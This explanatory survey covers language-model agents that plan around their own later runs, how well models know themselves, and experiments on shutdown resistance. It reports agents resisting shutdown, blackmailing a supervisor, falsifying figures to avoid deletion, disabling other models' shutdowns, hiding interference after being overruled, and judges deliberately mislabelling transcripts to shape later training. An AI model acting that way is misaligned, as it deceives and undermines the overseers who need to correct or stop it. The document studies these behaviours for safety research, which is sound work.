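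Context swapping did not work well here, so its success in the small tests is weak evidence that it would protect a real service. Hudson suggests that, outside the laboratory, economic competition could play the same role as the outer loop, much as the funders did in the example of the 100 forecasting projects.

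## Language models that write themselves into a plan

The recommenders in those simulations changed their own future inputs even though they had no model of themselves. A language model can make plans that include its own later runs, with almost as little self-knowledge. The LessWrong writer Veedrac showed how in a 2022 thought experiment, *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth*.

### A better way to get paperclips

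In the story, the owner of a large text predictor has tuned it to answer questions. The owner thinks it is safe for several reasons. It has no memory, and a single pass through its network does at most about ten seconds' worth of human thinking. Its training never rewarded it for gathering resources or becoming a better thinker. It does not know the date, where it is or whom it works for, and its training data never referred to this particular model.

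The owner opens a session with a stored prompt, which introduces what follows as a conversation with a smart, helpful, concise and truthful language model. When the owner asks for the best way to get lots of paperclips by tomorrow, the model names two online shops. The owner then asks for a better way, and the model replies with a short program to run. The program does four things:

1. It stores the name of a command for querying the model, along with a note that describes the paperclip task and explains how to query the model again.
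2. It sends the model this note and asks for a list of ideas.
3. For each idea, it sends the note again and asks for code that would carry the idea out.
4. It runs the code.

Every query starts a new run of the model, so the first run has written a plan in which later runs do nearly all the work.

To write this plan, the model had to know that language models can list ideas and turn them into simple programs. It also had to guess that the owner had such a model available, and the prompt's mention of one was enough for that. It knew nothing else about itself. The query command is a realistic invention, because the model cannot know how its owner runs it. (The program as printed also misspells the name under which it stores each idea, so the third step would ask for code without saying what the code should do.)

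In Veedrac's example, the model proposes the program because it is a better answer than the name of a shop. Veedrac does not assume that the model wants to keep running. Suppose any one idea gets the paperclips with probability 0.3. A program that tries ten independent ideas succeeds with probability 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 0.97. If the model could not run again, the program would be useless and the best answer would be a single idea. Being able to run again raises the probability of success by about 0.97 − 0.3 = 0.67, although the question was only about paperclips.

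The value does not depend on which model runs. In Veedrac's hypothetical, the owner forbids the model to call itself, and the model immediately suggests getting another model and giving it the same request. If the other model is equally good, the first one's continuation value is zero, but the plan still requires that some language model keep running.

### Two endings

In the ending Veedrac calls the true one, all that happens is that the owner reads the program and decides not to run it, because it might send thousands of emails or place a dozen orders.

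In the other ending, the owner runs it. The program might crash, or it might place some orders and stop. But a later run might infer from the note in its prompt that it belongs to a larger system whose parts are badly coordinated. It suggests measuring the remaining time and passing that figure on to future runs. The original program cannot be changed, so the code that carries out this suggestion has to recreate the program with the change included. Later versions add error handling and spread to other machines on the network. One branch starts keeping its results in a database and becomes better organised than the rest. It saves the other branches' programs and shuts them down, and the search for paperclips eventually kills everyone.

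In this story, the programs around the language model improve while the model stays the same. These programs write prompts for the model and run its answers. When a reader asked how one branch could stop the others, Veedrac replied that programs on an ordinary computer usually run with the same permissions, so any of them can end another.

The second ending requires a long series of programs to work without supervision, and Veedrac doesn't estimate how likely that is. Proposing the first program requires much less, and it is enough to show that a model can plan around its own later runs without wanting to continue.

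### What readers objected to

One reader pointed out that the story had denied the model any conception of itself, and asked how a later run could then consider its role in a larger agent. Veedrac answered that the prompt can supply the missing facts. Once programs are writing the prompts, a prompt may include a statement that it comes from a tree of repeated calls to a language model, a list of commands for making more calls, and a question about which tasks would help most. A competent answer has to take account of the system described, whether or not the model believes the description. This is a good reply, and the bridge planner likewise needed only third-person facts.

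A longer dispute concerned the claim that being an agent is independent of being good at optimisation. Another reader had offered this as a summary, and Veedrac had accepted it. The critic called it clearly false, because carrying out a plan takes thought at every stage and not just at the beginning, and complained that the post read more like a story than an argument. Veedrac replied that the model in the story does produce its actions one at a time. On this view, being able to produce a good next action is still different from being the system that carries it out.

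The critic's point about execution fits the program well, since the program is useful because it consults the model again after planning. But the ending in which nobody runs the code supports Veedrac, because the model produced the same plan and no agent resulted.

Someone else criticized the owner for relying on the model's weaknesses, which a larger model might not have. Veedrac thought most of the listed weaknesses were differences of kind rather than size. Another commenter wondered whether companies would train their models not to write programs that call the model, which would make the models less useful.

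### Agents made of repeated runs

Calling a language model repeatedly has since become a standard design. *Agentic Cognitive Depth* (Upreti, Sypherd and Belle, 2026) describes the usual language-model agent as a model in a loop, with components for planning, memory, tools and control of what happens next. The agent works through a task in a series of model calls, tool calls, observations and retries. The paper cites a benchmark with tasks that take more than 150 tool calls. In AutoGen, a framework for building such systems, several agents exchange messages and can all use the same model.

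Engineers have already built the loop in these systems, so the model doesn't have to invent a command for reaching itself, as Veedrac's model does. The method determines whether the model's plan depends on later runs. In Plan-and-Solve, one of the methods that Upreti and colleagues discuss, the model can write a plan and carry it out within a single run. In ReAct, the model chooses one step, sees the result and then chooses the next, so it has to keep running to finish the task. Other systems write out a plan and revise it as they carry it out.

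An invented example shows why developers accept this dependence. A user wants a report on ten companies, and the report is useful only if all ten parts are correct. One run that does everything succeeds with probability 0.4. If the first run instead gives each company to a separate helper run, and each helper is right with probability 0.95, the report succeeds with probability 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.60. Suppose the coordinating run can also detect each mistake and start one new helper to correct it. Each part is then right with probability 1 − 0.05² = 0.9975, and the whole report succeeds with probability 0.98. (Mistakes that all the helpers share would lower these figures.)

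If the service fails after the first run, the report from the single run still has a 0.4 chance of success, while the delegated report has no chance. A planner should therefore delegate if the service is more than about 41% likely to stay up.

The coordinating run, its helpers and the model they share can each stop separately, with different consequences.

| What stops | Effect on the report | Possible substitute |
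|---|---|---|
| One helper run | One part is missing | A new run of the same model |
| The coordinating run | Nobody checks or combines the parts | A new run that can read the notes |
| All access to the model | No further work gets done | Another model of similar ability |

A planner that delegates has little reason to protect any one run, including its current run once it has saved its notes. It may have a much stronger reason to preserve access to a capable model.

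### Which runs a model counts as itself

A model with a concept of what "I" refers to might judge a replacement for itself by more than how useful the replacement is. Hao and Ho (2026) tested this in *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* by teaching five open-weight models different answers to what they are. Separate versions learned that "I" meant the model's weights (the numbers that training produces), its running process, its model family, its goal or its preferences. Each version trained on 1,200 short dialogues that stated what "I" meant and what would end it, but expressed no wishes or value judgments.

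Before this training, the models referred to an identical copy running elsewhere as "me" in fewer than 1% of answers. Afterwards, the rate was 70% for the versions that identified with their weights and 0% for those that identified with their running process.

Hao and Ho then described a proposal to shut the model down, delete its weights and give its work to a substitute that met the task requirements equally well. The versions that identified with their weights accepted an identical copy in 74% of answers and an unrelated model in 18%. The untrained models accepted the copy in 47% and the unrelated model in 58%.

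Both substitutes could do the task, so concern for the task cannot explain the 56-point gap. By the substitute test, the gap looks more like a final preference, and the training data contained no preference of any kind. The models chose between labelled options in short scenarios, so the evidence does not show how they would behave as agents with real control over their own copies.

### How much models know about their situation

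A model that plans around its own later runs would plan better if it could identify where it was running and predict how those runs would behave. Researchers have measured both abilities.

The Situational Awareness Dataset (Laine et al., 2024) was an early attempt at the first. As *The Self-Execution Benchmark* (2025) describes it, the dataset has models state facts about themselves, recognise text they wrote, and follow instructions that require self-knowledge. It also has them judge whether a piece of text comes from a test or from real use.

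Later work concentrates on that last ability, known as evaluation awareness. In 2025, Needham and colleagues collected 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources and asked nine leading models to tell tests from real use. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) gives their best scores as 0.83 overall and 0.95 for transcripts of agents at work. These scores measure how often a model rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one, so guessing would score 0.5. Using newer transcripts from 13 benchmarks, *EvalDetectBench* found that the 12 models it tested scored above 0.75. It also corrected for the confounding effect of which model generated a transcript.

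Both studies asked the models directly whether they were looking at a test. A model that can answer correctly may not consider the question unprompted during a task, and judging someone else's transcript is easier than working out one's own situation. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) comes closer to testing whether a model can work out its own situation. It tells a model that there is a 50% chance researchers wrote the beginning of its answer, and asks it to decide whether they did.

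*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) finds conflicting evidence on whether models have situational awareness, and rates it "weakly implausible" that they do. Models can describe their training and recognise tests, but they may have memorised public benchmarks or learned stock phrases about themselves. The studies it reviews date from 2024 and 2025, so they provide little evidence about newer models.

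Knowing that a situation is a test also doesn't determine how a model behaves. A forum post, *A case for LLMs as Self-predictors*, discusses Google DeepMind research in which Gemini 3.1 Pro often recognised that a scenario was artificial and behaved unethically anyway. It behaved unethically less often when it thought the scenario was a trap than when it thought it was a puzzle or a simulation.

### How well models predict their own behaviour

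A language model cannot run itself to answer a question about what it would do, so it has to estimate, like the planners that could not simulate their own search. *Looking Inward* (2024) tested whether such estimates draw on anything that an outside observer lacks. The researchers trained one model to predict its own answers to hypothetical questions, and trained a stronger model on the same facts about the first. If the first model then predicts its own answers better than the stronger one does, on answers that neither model had seen, it must have some other source of knowledge. They also changed the first model's behaviour and checked whether its predictions changed to match.

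They concluded that models can learn about themselves by introspection. Later results suggest that this ability is narrow. Upreti and colleagues report that on MIRROR, a benchmark covering sixteen models from eight laboratories, what models knew about their separate abilities often failed to transfer to new areas. All sixteen models failed at predictions that required combining such knowledge.

In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) tested more broadly whether models can predict their own behaviour. They used nine existing evaluations of behaviour such as flattery, cheating at tasks and lying under pressure. Each evaluation has many conditions. In the flattery evaluation, each condition is a school subject, and the researchers counted how often a model gave up a correct answer in that subject when the user objected. They then asked the model to predict these rates.

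The twelve test entries came from six laboratories. Six entries were small or medium-sized models, and the other six were Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, each with and without extended reasoning. The table gives the average correlation between predicted and measured rates, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 means no relation.

| Information available | Who predicts, and about whom | Correlation |
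|---|---|---|
| A description of the situation | The model, about itself | 0.04 |
| A description of the situation | The model, about AI agents in general | 0.16 |
| The model's record in other conditions | The model, about itself | 0.19 |
| The model's record in other conditions | A different model, about this one | 0.28 |
| The exact test questions | The model, about itself | 0.24 |
| The exact test questions | The model, about AI agents in general | 0.28 |
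| The exact test questions | Other models, each about itself | 0.35 |
| The measured behaviour of other models | The average, without asking anyone | 0.53 |

More information helped, but asking a model about itself did not. The gap between 0.24 and 0.28 is small enough to be chance, but a model with real self-knowledge should have done better on questions about itself. The models often had distinctive traits to know about. Blandfort and Pawar estimate that the share of reliable variation specific to the individual model ranged from about 4% for ability in school subjects to about 97% for whether agents followed company policies.

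The newer and larger models' self-reports were not clearly more accurate. The gain was only 0.02 on the four evaluations that allowed a comparison, with a margin of error too wide to rule out a modest improvement. Where these models did improve, they improved equally at predicting other models.

Naming the model in the question consistently shifted predictions in its favour. Predicted rates of harmful behaviour were 15 percentage points lower when the question was about the model itself than when it was about AI agents in general, and predicted rates for school subjects, where a high rate is good, were higher. In planning, this bias would make a model's later runs look more useful than they are, as happened when the navigation program overestimated its own choice at the junction.

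Training a model on its own record has limited benefits. When Blandfort and Pawar trained four models this way, predictions improved for the kind of question in the training data, but the training also changed the models' behaviour. The models were then partly describing how they had behaved before the training, much as the retrained forecaster kept adjusting to a rate of bank runs that its last forecast had altered.

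Blandfort and Pawar suggest a reason why these results differ from the ones on introspection. A model computes its answer to a particular prompt in the same pass that could report on it, so training can connect the two, but no single pass computes how often the model gives in across hundreds of prompts. A planner that has to predict how reliable its helpers will be needs rates like this, and a table of measured results would be a better source for them than introspection.

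### Taking AI out of the training data

Models seem to describe themselves largely from a general idea of what AI systems are like, so one could try to remove the text that supplies this idea. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) did this in *Alignment Pretraining* while training language models from scratch. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters and was trained on 550 billion tokens, including repeats. The researchers used a list of blocked terms to find discussion of AI and hostile portrayals of intelligent machines, such as HAL 9000. The list flagged 9.3% of the documents for the main stage of training, which they replaced with other text from the same collection.

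Two more models were trained on the ordinary text plus synthetic documents, which made up about 1% of the total. One set of documents showed AI systems behaving well when faced with high-stakes choices, and the other showed them behaving badly.

The researchers then gave each model thousands of scenarios with two options. In one scenario, the model was in charge of designing its successor and had to choose whether to make it faithful to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the model's own. The table shows how often the models chose the bad option before any training as assistants. The synthetic documents covered situations like those in the first group of questions but not the second.

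| Training text | Questions matched by synthetic documents | Other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| AI discussion removed | 31% | 22% |
| Examples of bad AI behaviour added | 51% | 40% |
| Examples of good AI behaviour added | 9% | 6% |

Removing text about AI therefore improved the choices, but adding good examples improved them much more. Doing both made little difference beyond adding the examples alone. Tice and colleagues point out that many of the good examples show an AI considering the harmful option and rejecting it, which a model trained only on filtered text would rarely have seen.

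The advantage lasted through later training as an assistant. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model with good examples chose the bad option 9% of the time, and the ordinary model chose it 34% of the time. Filtering lowered the average score on seven standard tests only slightly, from 0.49 to 0.48, while the models with good examples scored between 0.45 and 0.47. These are small models, though, and the researchers could not afford to repeat the training runs to see how much the results vary by chance.

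The experiment is better evidence about behaviour than about self-knowledge, because the test prompts told the models that they were AI assistants. Even the filtered model therefore received the one fact that Veedrac's model needed. To stop a model from planning around language models, a filter would have to remove much more, so that the model never learned what such systems can do. Tice and colleagues deliberately left basic knowledge of AI in place.

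Filtering pretraining text also comes too early to remove most of what models say about themselves, because they learn it later, in assistant training. *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026) compared phrases in two large collections of pretraining text, the Pile and Dolma, with two collections used to train assistants. The phrase "as an AI language model" never appears in the Pile's 383 billion tokens. "I am an AI" was over 700 times as frequent in the assistant data as in either pretraining collection. The Pile predates ChatGPT, and newer web text probably contains more of these phrases. But even if a developer removed them all from the pretraining text, the assistant data would still teach a model to describe itself as an AI. Hao and Ho changed what their models called "I" with 1,200 dialogues, which suggests that very little assistant data is enough.

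### Whether denial removes a self-model

A developer could instead train the assistant to describe itself as a mere tool or to deny having any self. *A case for LLMs as Self-predictors* argues that this may hide a self-model without erasing it. A model trained to satisfy people has to predict what they want, including what they expect of the model. Its predictions will therefore contain some representation of itself, even if training discourages it from saying so.

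The post cites an experiment in which models rated descriptions of themselves. GPT-5.2 preferred to be described as a mechanical process or a tool, and rated identities with values or personhood much lower. Earlier GPT models and models from other companies preferred fuller descriptions. According to the post, OpenAI's training probably taught the newer model to play down its own abilities. The post argues that developers should treat it as a warning sign of deception if models describe themselves in ever simpler terms while becoming more capable.

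The ratings alone cannot show that GPT-5.2 is hiding anything, because a model without a rich self-model might give the same ratings. *Consciousness with the Serial Numbers Filed Off* (2026), a study of trained denial in 115 models, starts from the view that language models have measurable access to some of their internal states. If so, researchers could in principle check whether training distorts what the models report.

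Blandfort and Pawar found better evidence that denial can conceal knowledge. On a benchmark of harmful choices under pressure, models asked about themselves or any other named model denied nearly all such behaviour in every situation. When asked about AI agents in general, the same models could tell riskier situations from safer ones. Training had evidently suppressed the answer without removing the knowledge behind it, though this was general knowledge about AI rather than private knowledge the models had of themselves.

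A model's plans may be a better guide to how it plans than its self-descriptions. An experimenter could ask a model the paperclip question twice, giving it a working command for querying a language model each time, but adding the second time that the command will stop working in an hour. If the model proposes the program only when the command will last, its search is taking later runs into account. The model might plan this way even if it had learned to answer every question about itself by saying that it is only a tool.

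## Language-model agents told that they will be shut down or replaced

Since 2025, several groups have run experiments close to this one. They give a language model a task, put a fact about its future in its context, such as a coming shutdown, and watch what it does. Most of these models are agents that act through software tools one step at a time, so their behaviour is only indirect evidence about a planner that returns a plan for people to carry out.

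Some agents interfered with their shutdown, and others threatened the person who had ordered it. Chin (2026) argues in *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* that such behaviour comes from pursuing a goal with tools and an awareness of the situation, without any survival instinct. The preference for survival would then be instrumental, like the bridge planner's. Other explanations are possible, and they predict different things. An agent might have acquired a final preference for survival in training, be imitating stories about machines that refuse to be switched off, or have misunderstood what its user wants.

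| Explanation | Shutdown comes after the task is finished | A better successor has the same goal | The user clearly puts shutdown first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instrumental reasoning | No resistance | No resistance | Less resistance, if obedience is among the agent's goals |
| Final preference for survival | Resistance | Resistance | Less resistance, if obedience matters more |
| Imitation of stories | Resistance if the scene resembles a story | Resistance if the scene resembles a story | Resistance if the scene resembles a story |
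| Confusion about the task | No resistance | Depends on the wording | No resistance |

### Palisade's arithmetic test

Palisade Research, an organisation that studies risks from AI agents, published the best-known shutdown test in 2025. Thorstad (2026) describes the test in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*. An agent solved a list of maths problems, fetching each one with a command. Partway through, the agent was warned that the next use of the command would shut it down. Palisade counted a run as resistance if the agent still answered later problems. Of the thirteen models it tested, the three most capable (OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, and xAI's Grok 4) resisted in 88% to 95% of runs.

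Thorstad finds these rates unsurprising because the agents had a task to finish and no instruction to accept shutdown. When the user's message included an instruction to comply with a shutdown, GPT-5 stopped resisting and o3 resisted in only 2% of runs, but Grok 4 still resisted in 72%. Telling Grok 4 to accept shutdown even if it interrupted the task lowered this only to 67%. Telling it that shutdown took priority over everything else lowered the rate to 2%.

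Palisade also put the instruction in the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer writes for a model, and found more resistance than when the instruction came from the user. OpenAI's o4-mini then resisted in 23.4% of runs. In a one-week replication published by BlueDot, an organisation that teaches AI safety, o4-mini resisted in about 15 of 100 runs, and the difference could easily be due to chance.

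### The reply from Google DeepMind

Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind suspected that the agents did not know which instruction took priority. They built a similar test and ran Gemini 2.5 Pro on it 1,000 times under each condition. They used a stricter measure than Palisade's, counting anything other than immediate compliance as a failure, even if the agent only looked around before complying.

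| Condition | Immediate compliance |
|---|---|
| No advance instruction about shutdown | 7% |
| The agent must allow a shutdown if one comes | 84% |
| Shutdown takes precedence over all else, with an explanation of how to comply | 100% |
| The same, and a newer model will replace the agent, which will be wiped | 100% |
| Shutdown comes only after the agent has finished the task | 100% |

OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied in every run under the last three conditions. In its replication, BlueDot tried DeepMind's wording on o4-mini and found no resistance in 100 runs.

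A made-up example shows what these conditions can rule out. Suppose an agent gives a weight of 1 to finishing the problems and 0.6 to obeying a shutdown message. It resists shutdown until the problems are finished. If the user says that shutdown comes first, and this raises the weight on obedience to 1.5, the agent complies. Once the problems are finished, it gains nothing by continuing and complies even at 0.6.

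If the agent also gave its own survival a weight of 0.8, it would resist shutdown after finishing the task, because 0.8 is greater than 0.6, and in mid-task under the clear instruction, because 1.8 is greater than 1.5. None of the three models resisted in either case. Any final preference they had for survival was therefore weaker than their tendency to obey, though it could have been above zero. Rajamanoharan and Nanda also allow for a mild preference.

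The results are less helpful in separating instrumental reasoning from confusion. An agent that puts the task first and an agent that cannot tell which instruction takes priority may both resist until the user clarifies the priority. Gemini's written reasoning gives some evidence of confusion. In 33% of the failures without an advance instruction, the reasoning included speculation about whether the shutdown message was part of the challenge. With the simple instruction to allow shutdown, there were far fewer failures, but 89% of them included this speculation.

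One critic thought that instruction was clear enough, and compared it to telling someone to take a maths quiz but let go of their pen if anyone reaches for it. A person told this would not hide the pen. The DeepMind researchers compared the test to an escape room, where a player who hears that picking up the key will end the game may reasonably suspect that the warning is part of the puzzle.

### What Palisade answered

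A member of the Palisade team replied that Palisade had never claimed to find a survival drive. On this account, both sides think the agents resisted largely to complete the task. The team member added that instructing models to give shutdown precedence had not stopped all of them from resisting in Palisade's own tests. The DeepMind team also found Palisade's wording less effective than DeepMind's when it tried Palisade's wording in its own environment.

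The Palisade researcher also pointed out that someone who tries enough prompts can find one that produces or removes almost any behaviour, so it matters how hard the experimenters searched. Palisade had found resistance to shutdown in about the second set-up it tried.

Commenters also disagree about how dangerous it is for a model to resist shutdown only to complete its current task. Nanda thinks that a constraint in the prompt can override the task in such cases. He worries more about a model that carries its own goal from one conversation to the next. Another commenter replied that a model without a lasting goal will behave much like one with a lasting goal of survival if it concludes anew in every conversation that shutdown would hinder its current task.

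The arithmetic test supports Nanda's view for the models he studied, because the constraint worked. But Grok 4's 67% came after an instruction most people would find clear, so a user may need several attempts to find a constraint that works.

Thorstad is cautious about drawing larger conclusions because the evidence comes from one harmless task in one study, and most of the problem behavior after the first clarification came from Grok 4. He also argues that an agent may have several goals, including respect for people's wishes, so knowing that survival would help with one goal is not enough to predict what the agent will do.

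### Blackmail and a successor with the same goal

Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) placed agents in fictional companies. In the best-known scenario, Claude 4 could learn from emails that a supervisor planned to shut it down at 5 p.m. and that he was having an affair. Claude threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown. Models from other developers behaved similarly.

The study separated two kinds of pressure: a conflict between the agent's goal and its employer's, and a threat to replace the agent. According to a commentary by LawAI, an institute for research on law and AI, a conflict of goals was enough by itself to make agents act against their users. Harmful behaviour in these tests is therefore not always self-preservation. In a scenario where agents could leak company information, Claude Sonnet 3.7 leaked it in 4% of runs and GPT-4o in 6%, while GPT-4.1,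 Claude Sonnet 3.6 and Google's Gemini models leaked it in 99% or 100%.

Anthropic also tested the threat of replacement alone, in a condition close to the substitute test from the bridge example. The agent had no explicit goal, and the emails said that the new system had exactly the same priorities as the old one and performed better. An instrumental planner that believed the emails would have favored the replacement, but most of the models still resorted to blackmail.

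The agents' written reasoning suggests several causes. They often gave the replacement little thought and reasoned that shutting them down must be bad for the company because they had served it well. Some doubted that the new system had the same priorities, or distrusted the executive because of his affair. Others simply asserted that self-preservation was critical, or invented a rule that allowed it. Anthropic's researchers suspected a mixture of a desire to survive, faulty reasoning about the company's interests and suspicion of the set-up.

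Doubt about a successor can give an agent an instrumental reason to continue, as it did for the bridge planner. But a slight doubt gives only a slight reason, and the harm of blackmail would outweigh it unless the agent had much stronger doubts or cared very little about the harm. Instrumental reasoning can still explain the result, but only if the agents reasoned badly or believed little of what they had read.

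The wording of the prompt may also have contributed. *Tales of Agentic Misalignment*, a newsletter post by Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes an outside tester who traced the self-preservation to one line in the system prompt about the agent's ability to continue pursuing its goals. If the tester is right, the prompt drew the agent's attention to its own survival. Others quoted in the post replied that many real prompts will be just as badly written.

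### Whether the agents thought the scenario was real

An agent that believes a scenario is a puzzle may break rules it would otherwise follow. Gemini's reasoning in the arithmetic test fits this explanation. But *Agentic Misalignment* found that models behaved more dangerously when they concluded that the situation was real, according to a Jerusalem Post report citing TechCrunch. The models also often disobeyed explicit instructions not to cause harm.

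This counts against the idea that the blackmailing agents were just playing along with an obviously fictional scenario. It does not show that believing the scenario was real caused the blackmail, because a model that has already decided to make a threat may be less likely to mention that the supervisor looks fictional.

### Stories about AI, and what training can add

In 2026 Anthropic settled on a different explanation for the blackmail. Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says* reports the company's view that the behaviour originally came from internet text portraying AI as evil and interested in self-preservation, and that later training made it neither worse nor better.

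Imitation explains why a successor with the same goal made so little difference. Stories in which a machine learns it will be shut down and finds a secret about the person responsible are familiar, and the successor's priorities hardly change the plot. The arithmetic test doesn't resemble these stories. However, DeepMind's warning that the agent would be wiped and replaced should have evoked them too, and every model complied, so if the models had learned to imitate such stories, a clear instruction was enough to stop them.

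Training data can be only part of the cause. When Tice and colleagues filtered discussion of AI out of the training text, their small models still made most of the harmful choices. Anthropic's remedy also went beyond cleaning up the stories. The company said that training Claude on examples of good behaviour was not enough, and that teaching it why the bad behaviour was wrong worked best (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026, *Teaching Claude Why*). *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, by Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), reports that Anthropic's later system cards, the safety reports published with each model, record substantial progress on the original blackmail tests.

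A model could also learn from such text to value its own survival. Imitation would then have produced a final preference, making the two explanations compatible. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) shows that further training can produce what looks like such a preference. The researchers trained models on answers that treated the model's continued operation as worth preserving. Another set of answers recommended continued operation only for its practical benefits, with no personal stake.

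A second model then questioned the trained ones for up to eight turns, and a judge scored each conversation from 1 to 10 for self-preservation. The answers with a personal stake had the stronger effect. In one conversation, the model was a help-desk assistant at a university that was moving its accounts to a new system. The user repeatedly asked for a short note about an incident, and the model kept recommending that the university leave it running through the move, saying it had built up knowledge of the problems. The judge gave this conversation an 8.

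The assistant gave only instrumental reasons, even though its training had rewarded it for advocating for itself. An agent's stated reasons are therefore weak evidence about which kind of preference it has.

### Tests that vary the incentive

*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* rates self-preservation "weakly plausible" based on evidence from models released up to mid-2025. The rating describes the quality of the evidence and is not a probability. The review found that studies of self-preservation were few or narrow, and that none of the studies it covered gave strong reason to expect the same behaviour in real use.

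Newer tests examine what influences the behaviour. Hopman, Elstner and colleagues (2026) built four realistic settings in which an agent could scheme, or secretly act against its user's wishes. Without added encouragement, only Gemini 3 Pro did so. When it had to summarise a budget and saw that its own deletion would save the most money, it falsified the figures in 3 of 100 runs.

Phrases written to encourage the agent to be more independent and goal-directed raised the rate to 91%. Most phrases from commercial products had little effect, but one from a web browser's AI assistant raised it to 59%. The researchers then kept that phrase and varied the setting.

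| Change | Rate of scheming |
|---|---|
| None | 59% |
| Threat of deletion removed | 3% |
| The agent's analysis no longer decides the outcome | 7% |
| One file-editing tool removed | 7% |
| All tools removed | 63% |

The first two changes affected the agent as they would if it preferred to keep existing. It schemed when its existence was at stake and its analysis could affect the decision. The agent could finish the budget summary without surviving afterwards, so the task itself gave it no instrumental reason to scheme. The phrase about being goal-directed may have given it a wider goal, and Gemini cited that phrase to justify its deception.

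The tool results are harder to explain. Removing one tool nearly ended the scheming, but removing all of them restored it. Telling the agent that the user would read the spreadsheet later also sometimes increased scheming, apparently by reminding the agent that it could edit the spreadsheet first, whereas a careful schemer would have become more cautious. The team concludes that the behaviour depends more on associations with the prompt than on a consistent strategy. *Testing Scheming Drivers on Instrumental Convergence Evals* found similar instability in Gemini 3.1 Pro, where phrases encouraging long-term thinking had opposite effects in different prompts.

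### Agents that protect other models

If agents protect only what helps them finish a task, they should have little reason to protect an unhelpful model. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, a paper by researchers at Berkeley and Santa Cruz, tested this. An agent in a fictional company had to assess another model or manage its files, and doing the job faithfully would lead to the other model's shutdown. The agent had no instruction to prevent the shutdown, and its only information about the other model was how the two had interacted before.

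Kahn (2026), in *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models*, describes a study in which all eight models tested sometimes protected another model, by means such as inflating its marks or disabling its shutdown. When Gemini 3 Flash had worked well with the other model, it disabled that model's shutdown in 99.7% of trials. The agents protected helpful colleagues more, but gave some protection even to uncooperative ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 openly refused to take part, called the shutdown unethical and argued that the other model deserved an appeal.

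The agents' own survival was not at stake in these trials, and saving an uncooperative model did not help with the assigned task. Neither instrumental self-preservation nor a final preference for their own survival explains why agents saved such a model. Possible explanations in the study include role-play, patterns from the training data and an idea of harm that safety training made too broad. Haiku's protest fits the last explanation well. The researchers also do not rule out a genuine motive to preserve models, and Dawn Song, who led the work, told Kahn that her team does not know the cause.

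Gemini 3 Pro also disabled its own shutdown more often when another model was present, in 31% of trials compared with 1% when it was alone. Gemini 3 Flash reasoned that its shutdown would make its colleague "lose its partner". A fixed desire to survive would not explain such a large difference, but concern for the other model could, and so could acting out a story about friendship between machines.

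Lynch and colleagues tested agents that had objected to an experiment that would remove another model's ability to withdraw consent, and had been overruled by the project leader. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the experiment in 19 of 20 runs and hid what it had done in 11. Most other models also interfered in some runs, but nearly always told the team. In 12 runs, Gemini remarked that the scenario might be a test. It hid its interference in 7 of those runs and in 4 of the other 8, but the sample is too small to show whether suspecting a test affected how often it did this.

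### Agents that protect later versions

In another test by Lynch and colleagues, Claude models judged the work of other models and behaved rather like the realistic agent that protects its goals. Each judge read a transcript in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused on ethical grounds to follow an instruction, such as one to help maintain a system for watching citizens. The judge had to say whether Sonnet had followed its operator's instructions, and the correct label was always "non-compliant".

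The researchers changed only what the prompt said about how developers would use the label.

| Stated use of the label | Wrong labels, Claude Mythos Preview | Wrong labels, Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| "Non-compliant" trains later models not to refuse | 85.6% | 74.4% |
| "Compliant" trains later models not to behave that way | 16.7% | 3.3% |

The judges read the same transcripts in both conditions, so the difficulty of the labelling cannot explain the gap. They mislabelled the refusal when a truthful label would have discouraged such refusals in later models.

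The prompt did not specify whether those models would be successors of the judge. Some of Opus 4.8's reasoning referred to "future versions of me", while other passages contained objections to training any AI to obey harmful requests. The judges may therefore have been protecting a value in any later model, whether or not it was the same model as the judge.

Clearer instructions helped here too. A stricter definition of non-compliance cut Mythos Preview's wrong labels to 6.7%, but the model then gave no valid label in 75.6% of cases, mostly because it refused, which was allowed. The clarification stopped most of the deception, but the model still objected. When the researchers restored the original definition but allowed judges to decline, Claude models still gave wrong labels in 4.4% to 26.7% of cases.

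All 18 transcripts concerned surveillance or the welfare of AI systems, subjects chosen because Claude models often treat them as morally important. So the low rates among four models from other developers, between 1.1% and 14.4%, do not show that those models would judge honestly when their own values were at stake.

### Models that only recommend

*Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing a planner that only returns a plan. The models tested could recommend whether to replace an AI system but had no tools to act on the recommendation. In each of 1,000 scenarios, the model compared test scores for the system in use and a candidate replacement whose average score was up to 5 percentage points higher. The model answered once as the system in use and once as the candidate.

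The self-preservation rate is the share of scenarios in which a model recommends keeping the old system when playing that system, but recommends replacing it when playing the candidate. A model that decided only by the scores would have a rate of 0%. Thirteen of the 23 models had rates above 40%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest rate, 3.5%, and a version of Grok 4 Fast had the highest, 77.7%. Models often cited the cost and risk of switching when playing the old system, but dismissed them when playing the candidate.

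Role-play could produce the same pattern. A model that always argued for its assigned role would score 100% even if it had no concern for its own survival. To check for this, the researchers also asked the models to judge as outsiders. Models playing the candidate tended to make the same recommendations as they did as outsiders, but the most biased models made different ones when playing the system in use. The bias therefore came mainly from resisting replacement, though playing the system in use may also encourage that resistance.

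The researchers then added sentences to the prompt for two versions of Qwen3-30B, one of which reasons at length before it answers.

| Added to the prompt | Standard version | Reasoning version |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 76.6% | 33.2% |
| The other system is a competitor | 81.4% | 38.9% |
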